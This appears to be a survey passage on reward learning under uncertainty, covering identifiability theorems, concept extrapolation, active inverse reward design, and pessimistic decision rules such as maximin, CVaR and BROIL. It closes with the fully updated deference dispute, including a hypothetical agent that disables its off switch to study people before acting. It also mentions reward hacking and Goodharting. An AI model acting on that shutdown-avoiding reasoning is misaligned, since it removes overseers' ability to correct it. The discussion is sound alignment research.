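Most of these sources are good enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the agent learned, but they may not be if the environment changes. Suppose a robot crosses an icy path and skids into a flower bed half the time. One candidate reward function gives 2 points whatever happens. Another gives 10 points for staying on the path and −6 for skidding, which also averages 2. An expert who cares only about the average would act the same under both, so watching the expert can't show which is right. On worse ice, where the robot skids nine times out of ten, crossing is still worth 2 points under the first candidate but 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4 under the second.

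Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any set of average rewards for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward function produces exactly those averages and still fits the demonstrations from the old environment perfectly. The training data therefore guarantees nothing about those actions. The theorem requires rewards that depend on what an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, changing an action's consequences no longer leaves its reward open in this way, though rewards for states that never came up in training can remain open.

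Combining sources helps when each settles something that the other leaves open. In a single environment, most sources leave similar gaps, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments, as Ratner and colleagues did with their separate maps. Even so, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that it will never be realistic to eliminate all ambiguity when inferring rewards from behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

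### Preferences and irrationality

All these results assume that the agent knows how people turn preferences into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the agent can learn without that knowledge. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into a policy, and the agent sees only that policy.

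Suppose a woman always walks round a lawn. She may want to protect the grass and plan well. She may want to trample it but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. She may have no preferences and a planner that simply produces this walk. Or her reward function may reward whatever she does next, for its own sake. All four explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and they would still fit if the agent watched her in every possible park, because each can be extended to cover her complete policy.

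Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible, so observing behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Applying an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, they show that whatever policy the agent chooses, its regret under some compatible reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Pessimism doesn't help, because the opposite of each candidate reward is also a candidate. A policy worth 5 points under one is worth −5 under the other, so a maximin agent facing such a pair can do no better than a policy worth 0 under both.

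Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. Their argument has these steps:

1. Anyone who has the planner and the reward can compute the policy with a short extra program. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
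2. Anyone who has the policy can write down the "no preferences" pair and the "each step is an end in itself" pair with a short extra program. These degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program. The opposite of the right explanation is therefore about as simple as the right one.
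4. An explanation that people would accept has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large they are. This takes a lot of information that isn't in the policy, so the explanation is probably more complex than the degenerate ones.

The first three steps depend on the programming language, because the right explanation could be the shortest program in a language designed to make it so. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. They present the fourth step as a conjecture and support it with psychological evidence. For instance, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. But the case against simplicity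 does not depend on the conjecture, because a preference for short programs already fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite.

People can still work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that κ is positive, meaning that Alice tends to choose proxies that serve her aims. The data can't show this, because changing the sign of both κ and all the weights of the true reward leaves the probability of every proxy she might write the same. Given the assumption, her detour counts as evidence that she dislikes driving on grass.

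Assuming that people err only at random removes most of the ambiguity about their reward function, but ignores their systematic biases. Researchers can add known biases to the model of human behaviour by hand, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, or learn the model from data. Learning it requires either tasks where the true reward is known or a further assumption, such as that people are close to rational.

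The essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that no model of how preferences lead to behaviour will ever be exactly right, because a complete one would amount to a method for building general intelligence. It also lists as an open problem how best to optimise a reward known only to be within some distance of the ideal one. Pessimistic methods offer answers to that problem, but they depend on a correct estimate of that distance.

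When evaluators misjudge the facts, a model of their beliefs can help an agent infer what they value. In one experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball, although sometimes it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting the approval as a response to what the evaluator believed she saw. An agent that knew her belief would learn that she values grasping. Their theory represents a belief as a list of how strongly she thinks each feature is present, and her score as a weighted sum of these strengths. If two features seem equally present to her in every video, her scores determine only the sum of their weights. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the videos vary in enough independent ways to cover every combination of features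 that can occur. This result is theoretical and assumes that the agent already has an accurate model of her beliefs or a suitable substitute.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong later took up the more practical question of how an agent can notice that its training data supports several goals. In an essay written with Rebecca Gorman, he defines model splintering as the breakdown of concepts that are valid in one model of the world when they are used in another. Rewards that rely on those concepts also break down. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new model.

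Armstrong's idea resembles underspecification in machine learning, where many predictors have a similar loss. When the set of features is fixed, the difference is small, because the candidate reward functions are much the same as those that a loss margin would admit. His idea adds most when the agent acquires new features.

In the 2022 podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP), Armstrong discusses an AI system trained on videos of happy people. The designers want it to make people happy, but a reward for making videos of happy people fits the training data at least as well. A system that pursued the second goal might fill the universe with such videos. Armstrong expects a system that understands the world well to find the intended goal fairly easily, because the videos have much more to do with people than with, say, stock prices. He believes this strongly but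 says he has not proven it. A rival hypothesis, that the reward is whatever the sensor records, always fits the data perfectly.

Once a system has both candidate reward functions, it can ask its designers which one they meant, or choose behaviour that does well under both, for example by maximising the sum of the two rewards' logarithms. Generating the right candidates is the hard part.

In a simple example from image classification, all the lions in a set of labelled photographs stand on sand and all the huskies stand on snow. A classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by the animal or by the ground. The designers also have unlabelled photographs, some of which show lions on snow and huskies on sand. They can train two classifiers together, penalising each for errors on the labelled photographs and the pair for agreeing on the unlabelled ones. If this works, one classifier learns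 to recognise the animal and the other the ground, and a single label for a lion on snow is enough to show which is right.

The penalty for agreement is needed because nothing in ordinary training pushes it to produce two different solutions. The unlabelled photographs are needed because they determine which candidates are worth separating. Armstrong illustrates this with handwritten digits. Each training image shows either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit would also suffice to classify the images, so there are hundreds of possible candidates. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it is between left and right.

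This also limits the method. It can't help the robot in Lavaland if the robot has never seen lava and knows nothing about it. The method is better suited to cases where the new combination has appeared but nobody has judged it yet.

By the time of the interview, Armstrong and his colleagues had published a benchmark with photographs of faces. In the labelled images, smiling faces carry the word "happy" and the others carry the word "sad". When the expression and the word stop matching, the system has to produce one candidate based on the expression and another based on the word. The work was still limited to images, and Armstrong said he was aiming to extend it to reinforcement learning. He thought that whether the approach can handle concepts such as human flourishing was more an experimental question than a theoretical one. Sometimes a concept has more than one legitimate successor. Temperature,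 for example, split into a physical quantity and the sensation of feeling hot or cold, and more data about the world would not have shown that either was the real meaning.

Candidate reward functions that differ do not always conflict. Armstrong has proposed measuring conflict as the gap between the average of the best values the agent could achieve under each candidate separately and the best value it could achieve under the averaged reward. For example, two equally weighted candidates in CoinRun might give 10 points for touching the coin and 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, respectively. If the coin lies on the way, the agent can touch it and then run to the end, so both quantities are 10 and the gap is 0. If there is time to reach only one of them, the first quantity is still 10 but the second is 5, and the gap of 5 marks a level where it would be worth asking which reward was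 intended.

### Shrinking the candidate set with questions

An agent that can ask about the reward still has to choose its questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* turns writing a reward into a series of small choices between proxies. In its main example, Alice wants an assistant to book flights. She prefers cheap ones but would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight on the training list, a direct daytime flight for $7. She never has to consider overnight flights while doing this, so she forgets to penalise them.

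With ordinary inverse reward design, the assistant learns from Alice's final proxy only that the $7 flight is best. In the active version, it asks her to choose between two proxies that she would never write herself, since both ignore stops. One leads to an overnight flight for $6 and the other to a daytime flight for $8. To Alice, the overnight flight is as bad as a daytime flight for $9, so she picks the proxy that leads to the $8 flight. From this choice between two poor options, the assistant learns that avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her, which it could not learn from the best option alone.

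The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is, in bits if the logarithms have base 2. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two answers and Alice always answers correctly. The first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the information gain is 1 bit. If instead the options are equally good under every candidate and she answers at random, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. Subtracting the second term keeps the agent from asking questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice is indifferent.

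The number of options in each question limits how fast the set of candidate reward functions can shrink. Most of the experiments in *Active Inverse Reward Design* used a million equally likely candidates. Even with perfect answers, identifying one of them would take at least 20 questions with two options or 9 questions with five.

The experiments covered a flight-booking task with 100 flights and 20 features, and a ten-by-ten grid on which a robot had to stay near some objects and away from others. The agent asked 20 questions about a single training environment. The researchers measured its regret in 100 new environments, where it planned with the average of its posterior. In one experiment they reduced the number of candidates to 10,000 to include ordinary inverse reward design with every proxy available. That method did better at first, because choosing from the full list gives a lot of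 information about the best behaviour, but small random questions led to lower regret after as few as five questions. Carefully selected questions did substantially better than random ones. A selection method that builds a question one option at a time, and needs little computation, matched a search through 10,000 random questions.

Another experiment shows that a small set of candidate rewards is not necessarily safe. The researchers added terms for combinations of features to the true reward, so that it was no longer a simple weighted sum. An agent that allowed for such terms could still learn the reward from questions about simple proxies. An agent that assumed a weighted sum became just as confident, with low entropy in its posterior, but had high regret in new environments because its few remaining candidates were all wrong. A pessimistic planner would not have helped, since those candidates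 agreed with each other.

The researchers simulated Alice's answers with the same formula and value of κ that the agent used to interpret them, but real people may err in other ways. Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method also learns nothing about a feature absent from the training environment.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this last problem by having the agent ask a person about batches of environments it encounters in use. The agent selects one question for the whole batch, and the person answers it separately for each environment. The posterior after one batch becomes the prior for the next. Until the agent is sure of the reward, it plans cautiously, scoring each state either by the lowest reward among 10 or 100 samples from the posterior or by the average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

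Liampas tested this on 12-by-12 grids and counted Bayesian updates, each corresponding to one answer in one environment. The single-environment version came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 updates but never fully identified the true reward.

| Batches | Environments per batch | Questions per batch | Updates until the agent found the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
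| 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

In the last row, the agent needed only one question, but the person had to answer it ten times. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, which would have been less work, but the posterior never converged on a single reward because a proxy that works well in one environment may work badly in another. The comparison with the older method is also limited, because he lacked the computing power to use the best way of selecting questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design* and ran both methods with a weaker one.

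Of the cautious planners, the one that subtracted the variance once did best. While the robot was still very uncertain, the rewards from this planner's routes were much less variable than those from a planner that used the average, but also much lower. With a stronger penalty or the lowest of 100 samples, the robot tended to stay near its starting point and ignore the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". He adds that an extreme variance penalty could even favour an action certain to do harm over a good one with an uncertain result. The loss from caution disappeared at about the same time as the uncertainty, so in these tests the questions did more than the planner to make the robot useful.

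In a further experiment, each batch introduced new features, and the agent reached optimal performance after about 40 updates. However, the agent's list of features included them from the start, with values of zero in the earlier batches, and its prior already covered their possible weights. If the list had no entry for lava, the agent could not have asked about it.

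## Decision rules for acting on several candidate rewards

Questions can shrink the candidate set, but an agent often has to act while several candidates remain. It then needs a decision rule to combine a policy's values under those candidates into one score. Two agents with the same posterior can behave very differently if they use different rules.

### Averaging over the candidates

The most familiar rule is to choose the policy with the highest average value, weighting each candidate by its posterior probability. Write pᵢ for the probability of candidate i, wᵢ for its feature weights, and φ(π) for the average amount of each feature that policy π collects. The average value of the policy is then

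Σ pᵢ (wᵢ · φ(π)) = (Σ pᵢ wᵢ) · φ(π)

The bracket on the right contains a single list of weights, the average of all the candidates. An agent that maximises average value therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain that this average reward was the true one. Planning with the average in Lavaland would have ignored the uncertainty that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had computed.

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that averaging the candidate rewards is less reckless than it looks. "Goodharting" means optimising a proxy so hard that it stops tracking what people care about. He imagines a robot on a row of three squares. One candidate reward gives a point for every turn on the left square and has a probability of 50.1 percent. The other gives a point for every turn on the right. A robot that averages goes left and stays there forever, even though the other candidate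 is almost as probable. But suppose a person wants the robot on the right and doesn't yet know which candidate will turn out more probable. Averaging gives her an even chance of getting nearly every turn. A robot that kept walking back and forth would spend half its time in the middle and give her only a quarter of the turns. She has less reason to prefer averaging to a robot that changes sides just once, since that robot would guarantee her almost half the turns.

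Armstrong thinks that people fear the averaging robot because they know things about the true reward that the robot hasn't been told. The true reward may be complicated, so a prior that favours simple rewards gives it too little probability. It may be harder to increase than the other candidates, so the robot concentrates on the easier ones. It may also have diminishing returns. If the nth turn on a square earns 1/(log n + 1) points instead of 1, and points from later turns are slightly discounted, the averaging robot keeps returning to both squares without a special rule for caution.

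The robot's choice also depends on which compromises are available. If Armstrong's robot can also reach a square worth 0.7 points per turn under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right, it settles there, because the average of 0.60 beats the 0.501 of the left square. If that square is instead worth 1.5 and −0.1, the robot still settles there, even though this scores worse under the right candidate than doing nothing. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Rohin Shah points out that the analysis assumes the robot can't learn more about the true reward. If it can, optimising the average straight away is almost always a mistake.

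### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a delivery robot has three candidate rewards and can choose between three policies. Policy A takes a shortcut across unfamiliar ground, policy B follows the road, and policy C barely leaves the depot. Candidate 3 heavily penalises damage to the unfamiliar ground.

| Policy | Candidate 1 (probability 0.6) | Candidate 2 (0.3) | Candidate 3 (0.1) | Average | Lowest value | Largest regret |
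|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | −20 | 6.4 | −20 | 21 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 9 |

An agent that averages chooses A. A maximin agent looks only at each policy's lowest value and chooses the policy for which this is highest:

choose π to maximise minᵢ Vᵢ(π)

Here Vᵢ(π) is the value of policy π under candidate i. The lowest values are −20, 0 and 1, so the agent chooses C. Once a candidate is in the set, its probability does not affect the choice, so the agent would still choose C if candidate 3 had a probability of one in a million.

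Minimax regret instead picks the policy whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest, where

regretᵢ(π) = (highest value of any policy under candidate i) − Vᵢ(π)

The best values are 10, 8 and 1, so policy A has regrets of 0, 0 and 21, policy B has 5, 4 and 1, and policy C has 9, 7 and 0. The largest regrets are 21 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C, so an agent that follows minimax regret chooses B. Unlike maximin, minimax regret penalises C for the missed delivery. If the robot may pick a policy at random, choosing A 16 percent of the time and B otherwise lowers the largest expected regret from 5 to 4.2.

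*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* shows that maximin also handles trade-offs badly, using a model in which some variables may be necessary for anything else to have value. Suppose a caretaker robot looks after a building with 1,000 valves. It knows that exactly one valve is vital, and that the building becomes worthless if that valve breaks, but it doesn't know which one. Under the average of the candidate rewards, breaking a valve loses a thousandth of the building's value, which the robot might accept for a large enough benefit. Under maximin, breaking any valve loses all the value, because that valve is the vital one under some candidate. If a valve is already broken, the maximin robot will sacrifice almost all the building's remaining value for a tiny chance of repairing it.

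The essay argues more generally that any good reason for using a minimum is also knowledge about the candidates, which designers could use to build a better average. It acknowledges that this argument is not fully proven, and that a minimum might be safer in practice if people are too clever when they try to write down all their preferences. The form of the rule alone does not determine whether the worst case deserves priority, but the valve example shows how much a maximin agent can give up.

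### Conditional value at risk

Investors have long used rules that lie between the average and the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply one of these rules, conditional value at risk (CVaR), to candidate rewards. A policy's CVaR is its average value over the worst share q of the posterior. When q is 20 percent, half of policy A's worst share comes from candidate 3, where its value is −20, and half from candidate 2, where its value is 8, so its CVaR is −6. The CVaR is 2 for B and 1 for C, so the agent chooses B.

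Raising q moves the agent from maximin towards maximising the average. If q is below about 13 percent, it chooses C, as a maximin agent would. Between 13 and 56 percent it chooses B, and above that it chooses A. At 100 percent, CVaR equals the average.

A related measure, value at risk, gives only the value at the edge of the worst share. For A at 20 percent, this is 8, since A scores at least 8 with a probability of 0.9. It would still be 8 if candidate 3 assigned A −20,000 instead of −20. Value at risk thus ignores rare disasters, which are what a pessimistic agent is supposed to guard against. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. CVaR avoids both problems. Brown and colleagues use a definition that works for a finite list of candidates:

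CVaR(π) = max over σ of [σ − (1/q) × Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − Vᵢ(π))]

The sum measures the policy's average shortfall from the threshold σ. For policy A and q = 0.2, the best threshold is 8. The policy falls short only under candidate 3, by 28 points, so the formula gives 8 − 5 × 0.1 × 28 = −6, as before.

### Variance penalties

Liampas's cautious planner subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average. In the table, the variances are 78.24 for A, 2.16 for B and 0 for C. With a multiple of 1, the scores are −71.84, 2.04 and 1, so an agent using this rule chooses B. It chooses A if the multiple is below about 0.03, and C if it is above about 1.5.

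A variance penalty lowers a policy's score for unusually high rewards as well as unusually low ones. Suppose a policy D scores 1, 1 and 21. It is at least as good as C under every candidate, but its mean is 3 and its variance is 36. With a multiplier of 0.1, D's penalised score is 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and the agent prefers C. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because raising a policy's value under some candidate never lowers its average over the worst share.

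### Logarithms and soft maximin

Armstrong's sum of logarithms, mentioned earlier in connection with the videos of happy people, builds in diminishing returns. Suppose the system can divide 100 units of effort between making people happy, which has a probability of 0.3 of being the true goal, and making videos of happy people, which has a probability of 0.7. If value rises in proportion to effort, averaging puts all 100 units into the videos. The plain sum of the logarithms divides the effort equally. A version weighted by probability,

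score(π) = Σ pᵢ log Vᵢ(π)

puts 30 units into happy people and 70 into videos. No candidate with a positive probability ends up with nothing, because the logarithm falls without limit as a value approaches zero.

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the rule can't score A or B in the table as it stands. Adding 25 to every value solves this. Converted back to the original scale, the weighted version's scores are 3.3 for A, 4.2 for B and 1 for C, so the agent chooses B. Adding 100 instead gives 6.0, 4.2 and 1, so the agent chooses A. The rule gets closer to plain averaging as the added number grows, so how strongly it guards against bad outcomes depends on how far above zero the designers place the ordinary outcomes.

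Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, bring in negative values with a split formula. Their work concerns agents with several objectives, which might represent moral systems that each have some chance of being correct. The agent multiplies each value by a scaling factor, transforms it, and adds up the results. One of the transformations is

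f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Each additional unit of gain adds less than the last, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size. With scaling factors of 1, policy A's −20 becomes about −485 million, so the agent chooses policy B.

The transformation leaves 0 at 0, so an action that an objective rates as worse than doing nothing keeps its negative score. Strict maximin gives these negative scores too much weight. Smith and colleagues argue that with dozens of objectives, every possible action will probably score negative on at least one, so the agent will usually do nothing. If each of 30 objectives independently had a 10 percent chance of giving an action a negative score, the action would avoid negative scores only 4 percent of the time.

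They tested several transformations on four small grids, including one with a box that the agent can push into a corner. The agent learned faster with the split formula than with an established method that first raises the safety objective to a fixed threshold and then pursues performance. However, the agent could see both the performance reward and the safety reward, so the tests compared ways of combining known objectives and did not measure how well the formula works when the agent has to infer the candidate rewards.

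### Zero points

Adding the same number to every policy's value under one candidate reward can change which policy a maximin agent chooses, even though it doesn't change how that candidate ranks the policies. For example, the agent may choose differently if one candidate scores a day's deliveries from 100 to 110 instead of from 0 to 10.

Suppose the designers subtract policy B's value from each column of the table, so that B scores 0 under every candidate. Policy A now scores 5, 4 and −20, and policy C scores −4, −3 and 1. The maximin agent, which previously chose C, now chooses B. If the designers subtract A's values instead, the agent chooses A.

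| Policy set to 0 | Lowest value of A | Lowest value of B | Lowest value of C | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A | 0 | −5 | −9 | A |
| B | −20 | 0 | −4 | B |
| C | −21 | −1 | 0 | C |

If one policy's value is set to 0 under every candidate reward, the agent chooses that policy unless another beats it under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that rewards are relative and need a reference point. CVaR and variance penalties have the same problem because they also compare a policy's values across candidates.

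Setting a zero point therefore means choosing a reference policy, which the agent will follow whenever the candidate rewards give conflicting evaluations of the alternatives. For example, an uncertain agent stands still if standing still counts as 0, but tries to carry on as before if its training behaviour counts as 0.

These shifts don't change which policy averaging selects, since they change every policy's average by the same amount. They don't affect minimax regret either. Adding 100 points to every value under candidate 3 raises both the best value and each policy's value by 100, so the difference between them, the regret, stays the same.

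### Scales

Regret does depend on the scale of each candidate. Multiplying all of candidate 3's values by 0.1 again leaves its ranking of the policies unchanged, but policy A now scores −2 under this candidate and C scores 0.1, so A's largest regret falls from 21 to 2.1. The largest regrets of B and C are still 5 and 9, so an agent that follows minimax regret switches from B to A.

Averaging also has this weakness. Tripling candidate 3's values lowers the average of A to 2.4 and leaves B at 4.2, so the agent switches to B. *Probabilities, weights, sums* notes that an average treats probabilities only as weights. Tripling a candidate's rewards affects the choice in the same way as tripling its probability relative to the others. A posterior probability of 0.1 therefore has no definite influence on the agent until someone fixes the scale of the reward.

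The logarithmic rule is the exception because, once the zero points are fixed, multiplying a candidate's values by a positive number adds the same constant to every policy's score and so leaves the choice unchanged. Moving a zero point can still change the choice.

Armstrong recommends normalising the candidates, or putting them on a common scale, and accepts that every standard method introduces some distortion. One simple method gives each candidate's best policy a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. In the table, A then scores 1, 1 and 0, B scores 0.44, 0.43 and 0.95, and C scores 0, 0 and 1. Maximin and minimax regret now both choose B. The two rules always agree on this scale, because a policy's regret is 1 minus its value.

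After rescaling, the agent can no longer distinguish a candidate under which a mistake is catastrophic from one under which it hardly matters. The gap between the best and worst policies was 21 points under candidate 3 and 7 under candidate 2, but it is now 1 under both. The scale also depends on which policies are available, so adding a terrible fourth policy could change the choice among the other three. An agent has less need of an arbitrary scale if it can infer the strength of people's preferences from their error rates.

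### The planner in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the zero-point problem when they built the pessimistic planner for Lavaland. Before the main experiments, they used the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks to compare several versions of the planner, which differed in two respects.

One was how often the planner could change its mind about which sample was the worst. It could take the minimum over a whole route:

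choose ξ to maximise min over w of w · φ(ξ)

Or it could take the minimum separately at each step and add up the results:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ min over w of w · φ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t. Suppose the planner has two samples. In the first, the reward is −4 for grass and 0 for lava, and in the second, it is −1 for grass and −10 for lava. For a route that crosses one cell of each, the two samples give totals of −4 and −11, so the minimum over the whole route is −11. Taking the minimum at each step gives −4 for the grass and −10 for the lava, a total of −14, although neither sample assigns such low rewards to both.

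The planner that took the minimum at each step was substantially more robust, and this choice made more difference than any other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because of the sampling. Taking the minimum at each step works if one sample has a bad value for lava and another has a bad value for grass, whereas comparing whole routes requires a single sample with the worst value for every type of terrain, which a small set of samples may not include. If they are right, the extra pessimism compensated for a rough approximation of the posterior and might be unnecessary with a better one.

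The versions also differed in their reference point:

- **The initial state.** The starting position counts as 0 under every sample, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The training behaviour.** The average features that the robot would collect by following its proxy in training count as 0, so the robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there.
- **The other available routes.** The planner subtracts log Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)), with the sum running over all routes, from each route's reward. A route then scores well only if it compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

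The training behaviour worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the maps. Despite the lava, the robot could usually find a route much like those in training. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. The training behaviour would not help a robot that has to work somewhere without any familiar routes.

This comparison qualifies the main Lavaland results. The researchers selected the planner on the same kinds of task they then used to demonstrate the method, so the results show what inverse reward design can do with a well-chosen reference point. A designer facing an unfamiliar problem would have to guess which reference point to use.

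### Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning

Brown and colleagues leave the degree of caution to the user. Their method, called BROIL, maximises a mixture of the average and CVaR:

score(π) = m × average(π) + (1 − m) × CVaR(π)

The weight m lies between 0 and 1. If q is 10 percent in the delivery example, the agent chooses C for m below 0.24, B for m between 0.24 and 0.90, and A for m above 0.90. Brown and colleagues argue that a car facing an unknown object on the road needs more caution than a vacuum cleaner facing an unknown pattern on the floor. They also warn against ignoring the average, since a car that considers only improbable dangers might never merge onto a busy motorway.

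The method works with any probability distribution over rewards, including the posterior from inverse reward design. To find the best policy, it searches over how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value under each candidate reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the formula for CVaR adds only linear terms. The search is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Dividing the frequency of each action by the total for its state then gives the policy. For a grid with 3,600 states, the calculation took about two minutes on a laptop, given samples of the reward.

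In one test, the agent decides when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the risk of a very large cost grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set q to 1 percent, so CVaR averages over the worst 20. With m = 1, the agent never replaces anything. With m = 0, it always replaces parts in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two states before it. At intermediate values of m, giving up a little average value greatly improved the worst outcomes.

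The other test gives the agent a single demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator walks to the exit over white cells, but never visits the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red ones. The agent can infer that red is probably worse than white, but not by how much. The choice of zero point affects which route the agent takes. One version of BROIL uses each policy's value without adjusting it. Even with m = 0, this version takes a short cut through a red cell, because white cells may also carry a penalty and the longer route crosses more of them.

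The other version subtracts the value of the demonstrator's behaviour under each candidate. Brown and colleagues call this "baseline regret", although it compares the agent with a reference policy rather than with the best policy for each candidate. The demonstrator visited only white cells, so under this version entering any red cell risks doing worse than the demonstrator. With m = 0 the agent avoids red cells, and as m rises it takes more short cuts through them.

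Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with an older maximin method and a method that ignores risk. The maximin method avoided red, but because it aimed to match the demonstrator's exact mix of features, it often moved at random and was slow to leave the grid. The method that ignores risk also moved erratically, sometimes away from the exit. The baseline version of BROIL had a higher average and better worst outcomes than either. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on samples from the posterior that BROIL had optimised over, rather than on a fixed true reward, so BROIL's advantage on that measure is close to guaranteed. The test shows that the optimisation works, but not whether the posterior was right.

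The posterior also affects what "robust" means in practice. Brown and colleagues set the demonstrator's competence κ to 10, which allows for occasional mistakes, and the first version departed from the demonstration in one cell. With a large κ, it copied every action. They state that BROIL does not guarantee safety, because it protects only against the uncertainty that the agent represents.

As in inverse reward design, computing the posterior is the harder part because it requires solving many planning problems. The linear program also needs a finite list of states and actions and a known model of how actions change the state. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) removes both requirements by improving a policy's mixed score step by step, so the method also works for continuous movements and in environments whose workings the agent doesn't know.

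## The argument for assuming the worst, premise by premise

A pessimistic rule gives up some average value in return for a better worst case. The argument that an agent unsure of its reward should accept this trade has five premises:

1. The candidate set contains the true reward, or something close to it.
2. Candidates that agree in training diverge elsewhere.
3. A strong optimiser seeks out the options whose value it overestimates.
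4. The losses it risks are larger than the gains it forgoes.
5. Some available policy is acceptable under every candidate.

If these premises hold, the agent should choose a policy that does tolerably under every candidate reward, even if another policy has a higher average. The conclusion depends on each of them. If the true reward is not among the candidates, a good score under the worst candidate is weak evidence of what people will get. If the candidates never diverge, or the agent judges its chosen options accurately, it has little to guard against. Caution does more harm than good when the gains it gives up are larger than the losses it prevents, and it doesn't help the agent choose when every policy is terrible under some candidate.

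### A candidate set that includes the truth

Maximin guarantees a minimum true value if the set contains a candidate that never overrates a policy by more than ε points relative to the true reward. Each policy's true value is then at least its lowest value across the set minus ε, and maximin picks the policy with the highest such bound. If every candidate badly overrates the same policy, ε must be large and the bound is too low to be useful.

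Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of this with the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red and the target is yellow, which on a screen is full red plus full green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the colour values, the target's reward must equal the reward for grass plus the reward for lava. If the target is worth 10 points and grass −1, lava must be worth 11. Every candidate that rewards the target and penalises grass therefore makes lava more attractive than the target, so even the worst of these candidates does not penalise lava.

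Larger omissions have the same effect. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* points out that if the candidates mention only world GDP and human survival, no combination of them will make an AI care about happiness. The essay describes errors in the size of a weight as much less dangerous, because they usually change the result by a constant factor. Armstrong thinks getting the true reward into the set is probably the most important problem in this area.

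The natural response is to enlarge the set. In the discussion under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong, one proposal is to define human preferences as the output of a specified procedure and include everything the procedure could produce. That set would have to be enormous, which would make it harder to find a policy acceptable under every member.

A better reply is that the guarantee above requires only a candidate that doesn't overrate bad policies, which need not be the true reward. A crude candidate that takes 10 points off for any unfamiliar colour would keep the robot out of the lava, even though it doesn't describe anyone's preferences. A maximin agent only needs to have such a candidate in its set, whereas an agent that averages over candidates must also give it the right weight.

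### Fully updated deference

A missing true reward also weakens the argument that an uncertain agent will let people correct it. According to this argument, an agent will accept being switched off if it believes that people know more about its goal than it does. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, and MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. MIRI objects that the agent could learn what people know by studying them, and would then have no further reason to defer to them. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

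Suppose an agent has a plan worth 10 points under one candidate, which has a probability of 0.6, and −10 under the other. It can act at once, it can act but let people stop it, or it can disable its off switch, study people until it knows which candidate is right, and then carry out the best plan for that candidate.

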